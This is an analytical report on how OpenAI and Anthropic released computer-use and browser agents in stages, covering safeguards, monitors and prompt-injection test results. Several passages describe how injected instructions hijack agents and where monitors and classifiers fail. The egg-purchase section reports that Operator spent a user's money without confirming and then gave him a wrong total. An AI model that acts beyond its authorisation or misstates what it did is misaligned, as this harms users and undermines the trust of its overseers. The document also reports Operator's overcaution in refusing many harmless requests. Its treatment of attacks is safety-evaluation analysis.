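Anthropic had anticipated the low level of spam seen during the beta. Before the launch, its red teaming identified several possible abuses, including mass distribution of content, mass creation of accounts, and getting round age checks, but the company judged that none was imminent. *Building safeguards for Claude* reports that tests before the launch showed computer use could help people produce and spread spam. In response, Anthropic built new detection methods and gave itself the option of disabling the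 tool for suspicious accounts.

### What the findings leave out

Sumers and colleagues didn't publish how many people used the beta, how many accounts the system flagged, or how many Anthropic warned or banned, so "limited instances" of spam could mean three accounts or three hundred. Outsiders can't work out a rate from other sources either. Under usage statistics, the AI Agent Index lists only the 7,100 stars, a kind of public bookmark, that people had given Anthropic's collection of sample code. Without a rate, nobody can tell whether people misused computer use more often than the ordinary chatbot, or whether that misuse grew as the models improved.

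How much misuse went unnoticed is harder to establish, even for Anthropic. Reviewers first read the report on a user, and read the user's actual requests only if they agreed that the report pointed to a violation. They could therefore discover that the system had flagged an innocent user, but not that it had missed a guilty one. Sumers and colleagues checked the harm levels for both kinds of error against the reviewers' judgements, but they published no figures, and misuse that no reviewer saw would not count as an error. Anthropic knew that some of the users were red-teamers, so it could have estimated how much it was missing from the share of their attacks that the system flagged, without reading innocent people's data.

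Anthropic's monitoring may also have missed some traffic. In *Clio*, Anthropic said that its safety investigations covered a subset of the traffic on its own API and excluded certain customers, including trusted organisations with agreements that their data would not be kept. Sumers and colleagues did not specify whether their system covered developers who used the beta through Amazon's or Google's cloud service. Anthropic acknowledged that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. The layered summaries are better suited to rare events because they cover each user, but they depend on the model detecting the harm.

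The February findings also cover only what users did with Claude. They include no count of prompt injections that reached beta users, although Anthropic had warned of this risk at launch and developers were using Claude on live websites.

### What changed afterwards

The beta's clearest effect on later safety work is in Anthropic's tests of new models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic tested malicious computer use with human-written prompts and adaptations of real cases from its monitoring. The model was more willing than its predecessor to continue with suspicious requests, sometimes because it looked for a legitimate motive behind them. Anthropic responded with further training and new instructions on acceptable use. It used modified real cases again when it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic could not have written these tests without real misuse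 to draw on, but it hasn't published how many of the cases came from the beta or what they involved.

The beta did not change Anthropic's view of the main risks. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, the company listed malicious users and prompt injection, and said this matched its view before the release. Its measures against abusive accounts included warnings, extra instructions to Claude, removal of computer use, and bans. At least the option of removing the tool existed before the beta.

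The prompt-injection tests also do not seem to draw on attacks that beta users met. Anthropic built 176 test tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and observed that many of the attacks did not yet occur naturally. The model resisted 74% of them without added safeguards and 88% with them. By May 2025 Anthropic had expanded the set to around 600 scenarios. Claude Opus 4 resisted 71% without safeguards and 89% with them, so the stronger model was no harder to trick when it had no safeguards.

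The monitoring method has outlasted any particular finding from the beta, and Anthropic's later accounts describe far more serious misuse than marketplace spam. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The report covers Claude as a whole, so it can't show how much computer use contributed. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable or new and cautioned that they were not typical, so they don't show how common misuse is.

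## What did Operator's launch to Pro subscribers teach OpenAI?

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, who paid $200 a month. This was a much narrower group than Anthropic had chosen three months earlier, when it opened computer use to any developer on its API. Operator's users needed no technical skill. They typed a request and could watch, interrupt or take over as Operator worked on it in a remote browser.

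OpenAI hoped that watching this small group of Pro subscribers would reveal dangers its red teamers might have missed because they had to avoid causing real harm. In the launch announcement, OpenAI promised to extend Operator to the Plus, Team and Enterprise plans "once we are confident in its safety and usability at scale".

During the preview, which lasted almost six months, OpenAI admitted to a journalist that one of Operator's main safeguards sometimes failed. It also noticed that many people were giving Operator tasks better suited to another OpenAI agent. These are the clearest lessons OpenAI has publicly drawn from Operator's users. The figures usually quoted about Operator's safety all predate the launch.

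### The safeguards and their scores before launch

OpenAI first tested Operator without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email, and counted 13 errors. Users could have undone eight of these within a few minutes. OpenAI classed the other five as irreversible to some degree or possibly severe. In these, Operator sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed labels from emails in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

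The day after the launch, Keegan reported in *OpenAI's "Operator" is here to slowly take over your computer* (2025) that Operator had made "a consequential mistake 13% of the time", a figure that includes trivial errors as well as serious ones. The rate of serious errors was 5%, and with only 100 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The tasks were also OpenAI's guess at what people would ask for.

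OpenAI relied mainly on confirmations to stop such errors from doing harm. It tested them on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, and the finished model asked for approval in 92% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but didn't explain the calculation. If the estimate held in ordinary use, about one task in 200 would still go seriously wrong, or roughly two a year for someone who gave Operator a task every day.

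OpenAI also trained Operator to decline some tasks, including bank transfers and high-stakes decisions such as judging a job application. It declined 94% of these tasks in a set of synthetic requests, and in another test it refused 97% of requests for harmful actions such as buying illegal goods. OpenAI deliberately made Operator especially cautious for the first release, and in the company's standard test it accepted only 55% of harmless requests, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. The restrictions also limited what OpenAI could learn from the preview, since it could not see how well Operator would make the bank transfers it declined.

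On sensitive sites such as email, *watch mode* paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Operator was supposed to hand the browser back to the user to enter passwords and card details, and OpenAI did not record what users typed while they had control.

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios to which earlier versions of the model had been vulnerable. With no safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 62% of them. Written instructions alone reduced this to 47%, and the rate for the finished model was 23%, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI's reviewers judged only one of the remaining cases truly concerning. The test can't show how well Operator would resist unfamiliar attacks, because OpenAI already knew about every scenario in it.

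The last safeguard was a monitor, a separate model that watches the screen while Operator works and pauses the task if it suspects a prompt injection. It caught the one concerning case. On 77 attempts taken from red teaming, it missed only a borderline example that Operator hadn't fallen for. Shortly before, when a red-teaming session turned up new attacks, the monitor was catching only 79%, and OpenAI raised this to 99% within a day. Being able to fix defences that quickly gives a company good reason to want early reports of attacks. But the episode also suggests that the 99% applied to known attacks and could drop again when someone invented a new one.

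In this test, 90% of the monitor's alarms were correct. That share almost certainly fell in ordinary use, where attacks are much rarer. The monitor wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. Keegan counted 152 steps in OpenAI's demonstration of a grammar quiz. If each step brings a new screen and false alarms come at an even rate, false alarms would interrupt about two in five tasks of that length.

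The preview gave OpenAI a chance to measure how often users encountered real attacks and how many of the alarms were false. OpenAI reported neither number in its system cards for the next version of Operator or for ChatGPT agent.

### What outsiders found

Two weeks into the preview, Operator spent a reporter's money without asking him, as he recounted in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He had asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and had logged in to grocery services that had his credit cards on file. Operator found a dozen for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. The reporter told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it switched to Instacart, a grocery delivery service, and bought a dozen for $13.19, which came to $31.43 with a tip and fees.

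The reporter had walked away from his computer and learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone. Operator mentioned it only afterwards and gave the wrong total, $19.68. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists the purchase on its *Operator* page under 7 February 2025. Instacart was one of OpenAI's partners on Operator, and Instacart's chief product officer had praised Operator in the launch announcement for making it easy to order groceries.

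OpenAI told the reporter that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and had already begun to add stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations where the model should ask first. OpenAI was unusually direct about a safety failure in a released product, though it made the statement only after a journalist asked.

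A model that asks for approval in 92% of the cases that need it will sometimes buy something without asking, so the failure should not have surprised OpenAI. The company may have learned more from how it happened. The reporter had asked only for a price, and then gave a loose instruction about adding eggs. OpenAI's promise to detect ambiguous situations suggests that it had found a weakness in handling requests that begin as research and lead to a checkout page. Its own tests may have included few such requests, since testers checking confirmations will usually ask the agent to buy something.

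Only one safeguard protected the reporter's credit card. Watch mode can't have been active on the grocery site, because Operator would have paused when he left. OpenAI had named email and financial services as the sites that needed supervision, but a shop with a saved card can also charge a customer.

The same reporter ran into a less obvious mistake when he asked Operator to find a cheaper internet plan. It reported one at $13 a month, but when he checked the browser, he saw that the site had shown a minus sign. The plan cost $13 less than the $68 he was paying. When he asked for the full price, Operator got it right and also found in the small print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. OpenAI told him it was working on the model's perception. Confirmation requests don't protect against a misread price, because the agent takes no action that would need approval,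 so users have to notice the error themselves.

In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, a security researcher who had paid $200 for a month's access reported that he got Operator to leak personal data in tests. He said he had told OpenAI and that the specific attack had since stopped working.

Neither man was an official tester. The researcher got access because a Pro subscription was the only requirement, an advantage of selling early access over choosing testers by hand. Both also had professional reasons to push the product, look closely at what it did and contact the company when it failed. A busy subscriber charged $31 for unwanted eggs might cancel the order, or not notice the charge for a month. OpenAI could in principle find such cases in its own records, and before the launch it said it would use automated and human review to look for abuse and track how well its safeguards worked.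 It hasn't published an account of what that review found, whereas Anthropic published one for its computer-use beta.

### The May update

On 23 May 2025, four months into the preview, OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator with one based on o3, a newer model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI (2025) reported in an addendum that the new version asked for approval in 94% of the cases that needed it, up from 92%, and in every financial transaction in the test set. Injection attacks succeeded in 20% of the test scenarios, down from 23%. The new version also refused 13% of harmless test requests, down from 30%.

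The perfect score on transactions may result from the promise OpenAI made after the egg purchase. OpenAI did not make that connection in the addendum or give the number of transactions in the test. The improvement on prompt injection was tiny, since three percentage points on 31 scenarios is about one scenario.

The addendum contains little evidence that the preview changed OpenAI's methods. OpenAI trained the new model against injections, mistakes and harmful requests with "the same datasets and techniques" as the first Operator. It called the injection monitor its primary defence and described the monitor as unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the researcher's report that his attack had stopped working, unless OpenAI blocked the attack some other way or did not count the monitor's routine updates as changes. The addendum also has no count of the injections, mistakes or abuse that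 Pro subscribers had encountered since January.

OpenAI's document on the new version of Operator scores the first version at 0.37 for resistance to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and the new one at 0.97. In January, however, OpenAI had published 0.66 for Operator and 0.37 for plain GPT-4o, which suggests the later document used GPT-4o's score by mistake. The two documents name the measure differently, so the scores may not be comparable, but the improvement was probably smaller than it appears.

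### The lesson that produced ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's main lesson from Operator's users was that many of their requests were better suited to deep research. Operator could click and type on websites but couldn't analyse much material or write a detailed report. Deep research could do both, but couldn't operate a website or reach pages behind a login. OpenAI therefore combined the two in ChatGPT agent, launched on 17 July 2025, and added other tools, including a terminal for running code and access to connected services such as Gmail.

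People had to use Operator for their own purposes before anyone could see that they wanted something else from it. Red teaming couldn't have shown this, because red teamers try to break the product. A developer's own list of likely tasks couldn't have shown it either, because it will contain the tasks the product was built for. From 2 February 2025 Pro subscribers also had deep research, so many of them were probably choosing the wrong one of the two tools they were paying for.

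This was still a lesson about the product, as were the improvements to accents and conversation that OpenAI credited to the voice alpha. Acting on it made the product riskier. OpenAI warned in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that a successful prompt injection could do more damage than in earlier launches because the agent had more tools at once. An agent that reads dozens of web pages for a report and can also open the user's inbox gives an attacker more places to hide instructions and more to steal. OpenAI had acknowledged that the wider audience also added to the risk.

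OpenAI added some limits to compensate. It turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that an injection couldn't extract what ChatGPT remembered about the user. The terminal could fetch only images and certain datasets, such as official government statistics. The agent could read information from connected services, but for it to act on them, the user still had to log in through the browser. Once a task involved a sensitive site, such as an email or bank account, watch mode stayed on until the task ended. OpenAI said it might relax some of these limits later, and that for watch mode this would depend partly on what it learned from deployment. It also started a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws.

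In January, OpenAI rated Operator a low risk for biological weapons, partly because the model misread long strings such as DNA sequences on the screen. In July, it decided to treat ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and called the decision a precaution. It had worked with outside biosecurity experts and safety institutes to prepare.

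Plus subscribers got a different product from the one Pro subscribers had tried out for six months. It had a different model, more tools and a higher risk rating, and it reached them within days of its release to Pro. Whatever OpenAI had learned about Operator's mistakes on shopping sites still applied, but its lessons about prompt injections applied less well, because the new agent could read and access much more and no small group of subscribers had tested that combination first.

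### The later agent against the two Operators

OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent alongside both versions of Operator. The table gives the results from the July system card as percentages, and higher is better in every row.

| Test | Operator with GPT-4o (January 2025) | Operator with o3 (May 2025) | ChatGPT agent (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant or malicious instructions on the screen | 82 | 89 | 95 |
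| Resists theft of data already in the conversation | 75 | 80 | 78 |
| Resists theft of data that the agent would first have to fetch | 58 | 75 | 67 |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 92 | 98 | 89 |
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 90.8 | 92.1 | 91.0 |

ChatGPT agent did better than the first Operator on all three injection tests (the first three rows). It did better than the o3 version of Operator on one and worse on two. The larger drop was on attacks that send the agent to find sensitive data, such as something in the user's email. ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of these, compared with 75% for the o3 version, so one in three of the attacks that reached the model succeeded. This was the most important of the three tests, because the product's main novelty was access to the user's accounts. ChatGPT agent was worse than either version of Operator at refusing high-stakes financial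 tasks, such as transferring money between accounts. It failed to refuse 11% of them, compared with 2% for the o3 version.

OpenAI cautioned that the injection tests measured only the model. In the product, an attack that gets past the model must also get past the monitors, the confirmations and, on some sites, a user who is watching. A request to transfer money that the model wrongly accepts would face some of the same safeguards. In a separate test of critical actions, ChatGPT agent asked for approval before every financial transaction and every change to a document's permissions, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. The agent also passed all eight tasks that OpenAI ran by hand to see whether it would carelessly share private information.

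These results make the drop in refusals less alarming, but they don't show how safe the whole system was. OpenAI didn't publish a score for the model and its safeguards working together, or the number of cases behind each percentage. Without those case counts, outsiders can't tell whether the eight-point difference on data theft is a real decline or chance.

Small differences between the cards mean even less, because changes in the test moved the score about as much as the change of model did. In May, OpenAI reported confirmation rates of 92% and 94% for the two Operators. In July, it reported 90.8% and 92.1% for the same two models, and said that flaws in the test made ChatGPT agent's rate look lower than it was.

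For the part of the July card that covers requests for banned content, OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on conversations meant to be representative of real use. For the tests of what an agent does on the web, the only sources it named were red teaming and synthetic examples. The visual-browser tests in the first three rows, for instance, were based on scenarios that red teamers had identified. Outside cybersecurity firms did some of the red teaming, and OpenAI withheld details of the attacks and its fixes to avoid giving later attackers a guide. The same concern may explain why it didn't describe particular attacks from the preview, but a count of how many subscribers had encountered one would be of little use to an attacker.

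### What became of ChatGPT agent

On 9 July 2026, almost a year after ChatGPT agent came out, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work. *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes it as an agent that can work across a person's apps and files for hours and produce finished documents, spreadsheets and websites. On the web and on phones, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers got it first, and Plus and Business subscribers were due to follow within days. In the desktop app, OpenAI made it available on every plan, including the free one.

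By late 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT agent. Its help page now opens with a notice that the agent "is no longer available" and a recommendation to use ChatGPT Work instead, but the notice is undated. Some subscribers seem to have found out when the option disappeared from their menus. On the company's forum, Bradleycooper complained in *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)* that it had vanished without notice, and other paying users reported the same. Someone signing as "Mark G." replied that the problem was under investigation and suggested typing the agent's name in the request or updating the app. Some subscribers later wrote that typing the name no longer worked either.

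OpenAI has kept some of Operator's safeguards. On 25 August 2026, it let ChatGPT Work carry out tasks on some websites that require a login, such as booking an appointment at a motor vehicle office or filling in a passport renewal form. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the agent always asks for confirmation before consequential actions such as a payment, and the user still enters the password. But OpenAI's attitude to supervision has changed. Watch mode stopped Operator when the user left a sensitive page, while OpenAI now advertises that people can hand off a task and "step away while it keeps working". In September it added monitoring to its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, that can pause a conversation when an agent may have misunderstood the user's instructions, roughly as Operator did when it bought the eggs.

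OpenAI still starts with its most expensive plans. On 29 September it introduced "dots", agents that each have a cloud computer and keep working between conversations. It offered them first to Business Premium subscribers and to Pro subscribers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A month later, it began a beta for texting with dots, open only to Pro subscribers in the United States. Operator's launch had the same restriction, but US Pro subscribers are no longer the same group, because Pro now comes in versions at $100, $200 and $500 a month.

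## How did Claude's browser agent go from 1,000 testers to general release?

Anthropic gave its browser extension to 1,000 subscribers on 26 August 2025 and made it generally available exactly a year later. In between, it stayed with one product, expanded access in stages, and published new attack success rates. OpenAI, by contrast, had replaced Operator with the riskier ChatGPT agent without first trying the new combination of tools on a small group.

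Anthropic first named the extension Claude for Chrome and later renamed it Claude in Chrome. It puts Claude in a browser side panel, where the model can read pages, click, type and fill in forms. Operator worked in a remote browser and could reach users' accounts only after they logged in there. The extension works in the user's own browser, with the accounts that are already open, so an attacker who hijacks Claude may be able to reach the user's email or work systems immediately.

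Anthropic's release notes for the extension give dates for five stages in 2025. The sixth stage's date comes from a Japanese trade report, @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？* (2026).

| Date | Who had access | What Claude could newly do |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Act in the browser, asking before high-risk actions |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Keep working while the user is in another tab |
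| 29 September 2025 | Everyone else on the Max waitlist | Work across several tabs and notify the user when it needs permission |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Carry out a whole plan after one approval, or run on a schedule |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans, as a beta | Take browser tasks from Claude's desktop app and its coding tool, Claude Code |
| 26 August 2026 | All paid plans, as a general release | Approve its own actions after an automatic check |

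The general release gave no new users access, because every paid plan had already had the beta for eight months. Free users still had no access, and Anthropic did not explain why in the announcement. A day after the release, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic abre Claude in Chrome a todos sus planes pagos* (2026), Anthropic's help centre and the Chrome Web Store still called the extension a beta. In November 2026, Anthropic's safety guide, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, still listed it as "in beta in the Chrome browser".

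Claude became more independent as the audience grew. The first testers normally had to approve each step when Claude made purchases, published something or shared personal data, although they could opt into an experimental "autonomous mode". By August 2026 Claude was approving most of its own steps, so the 1,000 testers had tried a more closely supervised product than the one Anthropic eventually released.

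### Who the testers were supposed to be

Anthropic wanted testers who were comfortable with Claude taking actions on their behalf and "who don't have setups that are safety-critical or otherwise sensitive", according to *Piloting Claude in Chrome*. It advised them to start with trusted sites and to keep the extension away from financial, legal and medical information. It also blocked Claude from financial services, adult content and pirated material. Anthropic did not explain what counted as a sensitive setup or whether it would check, so it relied on applicants to judge their own risk.

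These rules protected the testers but limited what Anthropic could learn from the pilot. Someone who plants a prompt injection would most like to reach a bank account or a company's customer records, and Anthropic had asked the people with the most to lose not to take part. If the testers suffered little harm, the rules may have been part of the reason. Anthropic also couldn't learn how Claude behaved on banking sites, because Claude couldn't open them during the pilot. According to the safety guide, Claude can now open them with the user's permission.

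The guide still advises people not to use the extension for financial accounts, legal documents, health information, other people's personal information or work accounts with sensitive company data. Yet Anthropic promotes it for internal dashboards, vendor portals and working through an inbox, which usually contains other people's personal information. Many ordinary subscribers will therefore use the extension in ways that Anthropic asked its testers to avoid and still warns against.

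### The tests behind each expansion

Before the pilot, Anthropic attacked the extension with 123 test cases built around 29 scenarios. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. New safeguards cut this to 11.2%. Anthropic ran all the tests in autonomous mode, so users who kept the normal confirmations had some further protection. A separate set covered four kinds of attack specific to browsers, such as instructions in an invisible form field or a tab title. On these, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

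With the safeguards on, the extension resisted attacks better than Anthropic's older computer-use tool, which had been open to any developer on its API for ten months. So the attack rate alone can't explain why Anthropic limited the extension to 1,000 people. A likelier reason is that the extension works inside people's own browsers, whereas Anthropic had advised developers to run computer use on an isolated machine.

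Willison, who had written two days earlier that he expected no browser extension of this kind to be safe, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He credited Anthropic with being unusually open about the danger but doubted that ordinary users could judge it. His standard is harsh, but it suits the problem because one instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. An attack that fails eight times out of nine may still work on many of them.

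Anthropic had promised to get its attack rates "much closer to zero" before making the extension more widely available. Three weeks later it expanded access from 1,000 users to 10,000, and two weeks after that it admitted the rest of the waitlist. The release notes for both dates list new features but no new attack rates. Anthropic may have considered 10,000 people from a waitlist still a limited preview, in which case it kept its promise, but outsiders had no evidence at that point that the extension had become safer.

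On 24 November, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers and published results from a new test. In this test, an automated attacker tries and combines techniques known to work, making 100 attempts in each web environment. With the safeguards from the August launch, 10.7% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, and improved safeguards reduced this to 2.0%. Claude Opus 4.5, released the same day, had the lowest attack success rate, at 1.4%. The rate was 2.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had made the extension's default model in October.

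On this test, the August safeguards lowered the rate only from 13.8% to 10.7% for Sonnet 4 and from 8.0% to 7.6% for Opus 4.5, though they had more than halved it on the original cases. Perhaps they worked best against the attacks Anthropic had in mind when it built them. The improved safeguards might have had the same weakness, and nobody could tell without trying better attacks.

Anthropic acknowledged that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk". It extended the beta to every paid plan 24 days later.

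### A harder test

When Anthropic announced general availability in the summer of 2026, it reported that no attack on its old test had succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the extra safeguards, and that it had therefore retired the test. Anthropic said the test originated in the pilot but compared the new results with those from November 2025, so the test was probably the automated attacker, or a later version of it, rather than the original 123 cases.

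The replacement test, which Anthropic described in the system card for Claude Opus 5, uses attacks from professional red teamers. It has 129 web environments that Anthropic keeps out of Claude's training, and the attacker gets ten attempts in each. @IT reported that the red teamers wrote the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows the results alongside those of the earlier tests. Each row reflects the safeguards Anthropic had when it ran the test, except the row for Opus 4.5 in 2026.

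| Test | Model | Attack success rate without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 123 cases | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025: automated attacker | Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| November 2025: automated attacker | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026: professional red teamers | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the safeguards of November 2025 |
| 2026: professional red teamers | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
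| 2026: professional red teamers | Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| 2026: professional red teamers | Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| 2026: professional red teamers | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 1.4% with the best defences available in November 2025, and Anthropic opened the extension to all paying customers soon afterwards. Against professional attackers, with roughly the same defences, the rate was 16.7%. People who joined during the beta were therefore more exposed to skilled attackers than the published figure suggested. They also had some protection that the test did not include, because Claude still asked them to approve risky actions. Real attackers in 2025 may not have known the professionals' techniques.

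Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 were easier to fool than the older Opus 4.5. Nearly all of the improvement for those two came from the safeguards, which cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to one in 1,290 attempts. With safeguards on, Claude Fable 5 was the weakest of the newer models, with 0.3% of attacks succeeding. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on it by hand and found that all were low severity.

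The zeros are uncertain too. Even if the 129 environments were a random sample of real attacks, an attacker who failed in all of them might still succeed in about 2% of others. They weren't a random sample, and the red teamers had practised on an older model. Someone who practised directly against Opus 5 and its safeguards might succeed.

### Why the percentages don't form a single trend

The fall in the success rate from 23.6% to almost nothing in a year may not be due to the product alone, because the rate also depends on the test, and Anthropic changed several things between tests.

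The most obvious change across the three tests was the attacker. The first test used a set of cases, the second used a program that recombined known tricks, and the third used people who break AI systems professionally. Opus 4.5 did far better against the program than against the people.

The reported success rate of attacks also depends on the number of attempts and what the developer counts. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments (8.5%). The gap was larger in a test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, but the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, according to VentureBeat. The same model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment.

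Anthropic explained in the Opus 4.5 system card that models take different routes through a website and so encounter different numbers of hidden instructions. It therefore counted only the attacks each model encountered. Otherwise, a model that got lost on the way to a malicious email would have looked safe.

In the same test, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether an attack had worked. Anthropic warned that the model almost never missed a successful attack but might count some failed ones as successes, so the rates published in November 2025 may have been too high. For the 2026 announcement, Anthropic used a more capable grader and reviewed successful attacks by hand. It also let the models reason at length before acting, which it had not done in November. With these changes and with safeguards on, Opus 4.5 scored 0.00% on the retired test, @IT reported. The same model had earlier scored 1.4%.

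Extra reasoning doesn't always help. It made Opus 4.8 easier to attack in the browser, where the attack success rate was 31.5% with it and 17.8% without. In an earlier test of desktop control, Opus 4.5 resisted every attack when it reasoned at length, but when it didn't, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded in 28.6% of the scenarios. A single figure for "Claude" hides these differences, and versions can be compared reliably only if they faced the same attacks under the same settings.

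### How the safeguards work

Anthropic now relies on three main layers of defence. Two of them are separate from the model that carries out the task, and they act at different times.

The first is training, for which Anthropic keeps a library of prompt injections and adds an attack when it succeeds against a current model. It uses the library to train later models and to update the safeguards in use. During training, Claude works on simulated web pages that contain hidden instructions, and Anthropic rewards it for recognising and refusing them, even when they look official or urgent. In an earlier test, a phishing email had tricked Claude into deleting a user's messages. By the start of the pilot, Claude could recognise that email as phishing.

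The second layer checks the contents of web pages, which Claude reads by calling a tool. Detectors that Anthropic calls *probes* scan what the tool returns for anything that looks like an injected instruction. If a probe finds something, Claude gets a warning to treat the text with suspicion and, if necessary, to ask the user before acting. The probe does not remove the text, so Claude can still make the wrong decision.

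Anthropic added the third layer, a check on Claude's outgoing actions, after the pilot. Before Claude opens a new site or enters text, a classifier compares the action with the user's original request and blocks it if they don't match. For example, a user might ask Claude to draft replies to their emails, one of which contains a hidden order to forward the rest to a stranger. Even if the probe misses the order and Claude tries to obey it, the classifier should block the forwarding because the user never asked for it. Claude also still asks before certain costly or irreversible steps, such as purchases, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*.

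Anthropic has not published separate results for the two outer layers in the browser, but the classifier probably lowers the rate more than the probes do. The November 2025 probes reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%. In a 2026 test of desktop control, probes alone cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, a far smaller drop than the two layers together produced in the browser.

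A classifier of this kind can miss a harmful action that fits the user's request. If someone asks Claude to find a good hotel and fill in the booking form, hidden text on a page could steer it to a worse hotel, and every click would still match the instructions. This resembles the corrupted answers that OpenAI had warned about with deep research. The classifier also can't make up for a vague request, since it can compare the action only with the user's words.

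Anthropic also measured the near-zero attack rates with automatic approval switched on, and its safety guide ties the screening of actions to that mode. A cautious user who approves each action by hand seems to lose the classifier and rely on the probes and their own attention. Anthropic didn't publish an attack rate for people who work that way, and it would depend on how carefully they read what they approve.

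An attack success rate measures only whether Claude obeys hidden text, so it does not cover flaws in the extension's own code. In March 2026, during the beta, outside researchers reported such a flaw that could have exposed users' data, and Anthropic patched it, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn Claude Chrome extension could let hackers hijack online browsing*.

### What the pilot contributed

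Anthropic meant to use the pilot to find attacks that its own tests would miss, and to design better permission controls based on how people wanted to work with Claude.

In November 2025, Anthropic added a note to the pilot's announcement, promising that its post on prompt injection would include "learnings from the pilot". The post describes training on simulated pages, better classifiers and attacks by expert red teamers, but it doesn't attribute any of these improvements to something a pilot user encountered. Anthropic could have produced all the attack rates it published that month without outside testers.

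The best evidence that the testers contributed came nine months later, when Anthropic said its attack library drew on its own automated attackers, external red teamers and "real-world monitoring". So Anthropic learns from attacks on real users or in real traffic. The rule for adding to the library implies that some of these real-world attacks fooled a current model, in a user's browser or when staff tried them again.

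It is much harder to say how much of this came from the pilot, because Anthropic did not publish how many attacks came from each source. Its monitoring may cover other Claude products as well as the extension, and since December 2025 it has covered a much larger group of browser users. The pilot was limited to the first 1,000 testers for only three weeks. They may have contributed dozens of attacks or none, and Anthropic hasn't published how many of them encountered a prompt injection.

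There are clearer signs that users shaped the product. Anthropic called the link to Claude Code, which arrived in December, its "most requested feature". The option to approve a whole plan once, instead of each step, looks like the kind of permission control Anthropic had hoped to develop, although the company didn't attribute it to testers' feedback.

Experts probably deserve more of the credit for the safety work than ordinary users do. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that human security researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks, and the harder test later confirmed this when the product Anthropic was then selling did poorly on it. Those researchers didn't need the extension to be on sale. Ordinary users could still have shown how often attacks occur on the sites people visit and how many harmless pages set off the safeguards, but Anthropic has published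 neither figure.

### Faster releases for other agents

Anthropic moved much faster with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs in Claude's desktop app and can use the files on a person's computer. Max subscribers with Macs got it as a research preview on 12 January 2026, and Pro subscribers followed four days later, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Pro subscribers had waited almost four months for the browser extension. Cowork became generally available on 9 April, 87 days after the preview began.

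In March, while Cowork was still a preview, Anthropic also let Pro and Max subscribers have Claude operate their computers directly, and they could assign it tasks by phone while away. In 2024, Anthropic had advised developers to confine Claude's computer use to a separate virtual machine. In the release notes, Anthropic attached no safety condition to any of these steps and named no lesson from one stage that justified the next.

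In August 2026 Anthropic gave Cowork its own browser. *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* announced that it would reach Pro, Max and Team subscribers within about a week and be on by default, while Enterprise administrators had to turn it on themselves. It has the same safeguards as the Chrome extension, so it benefits from a year of work on the extension. It is also safer in one respect, because it limits what a hijacked agent can reach, which helps even against unforeseen attacks. Claude can't see the user's own tabs or passwords, and when people copy their logins across, the browser leaves out banking, email and single sign-on sites unless they choose to include them.

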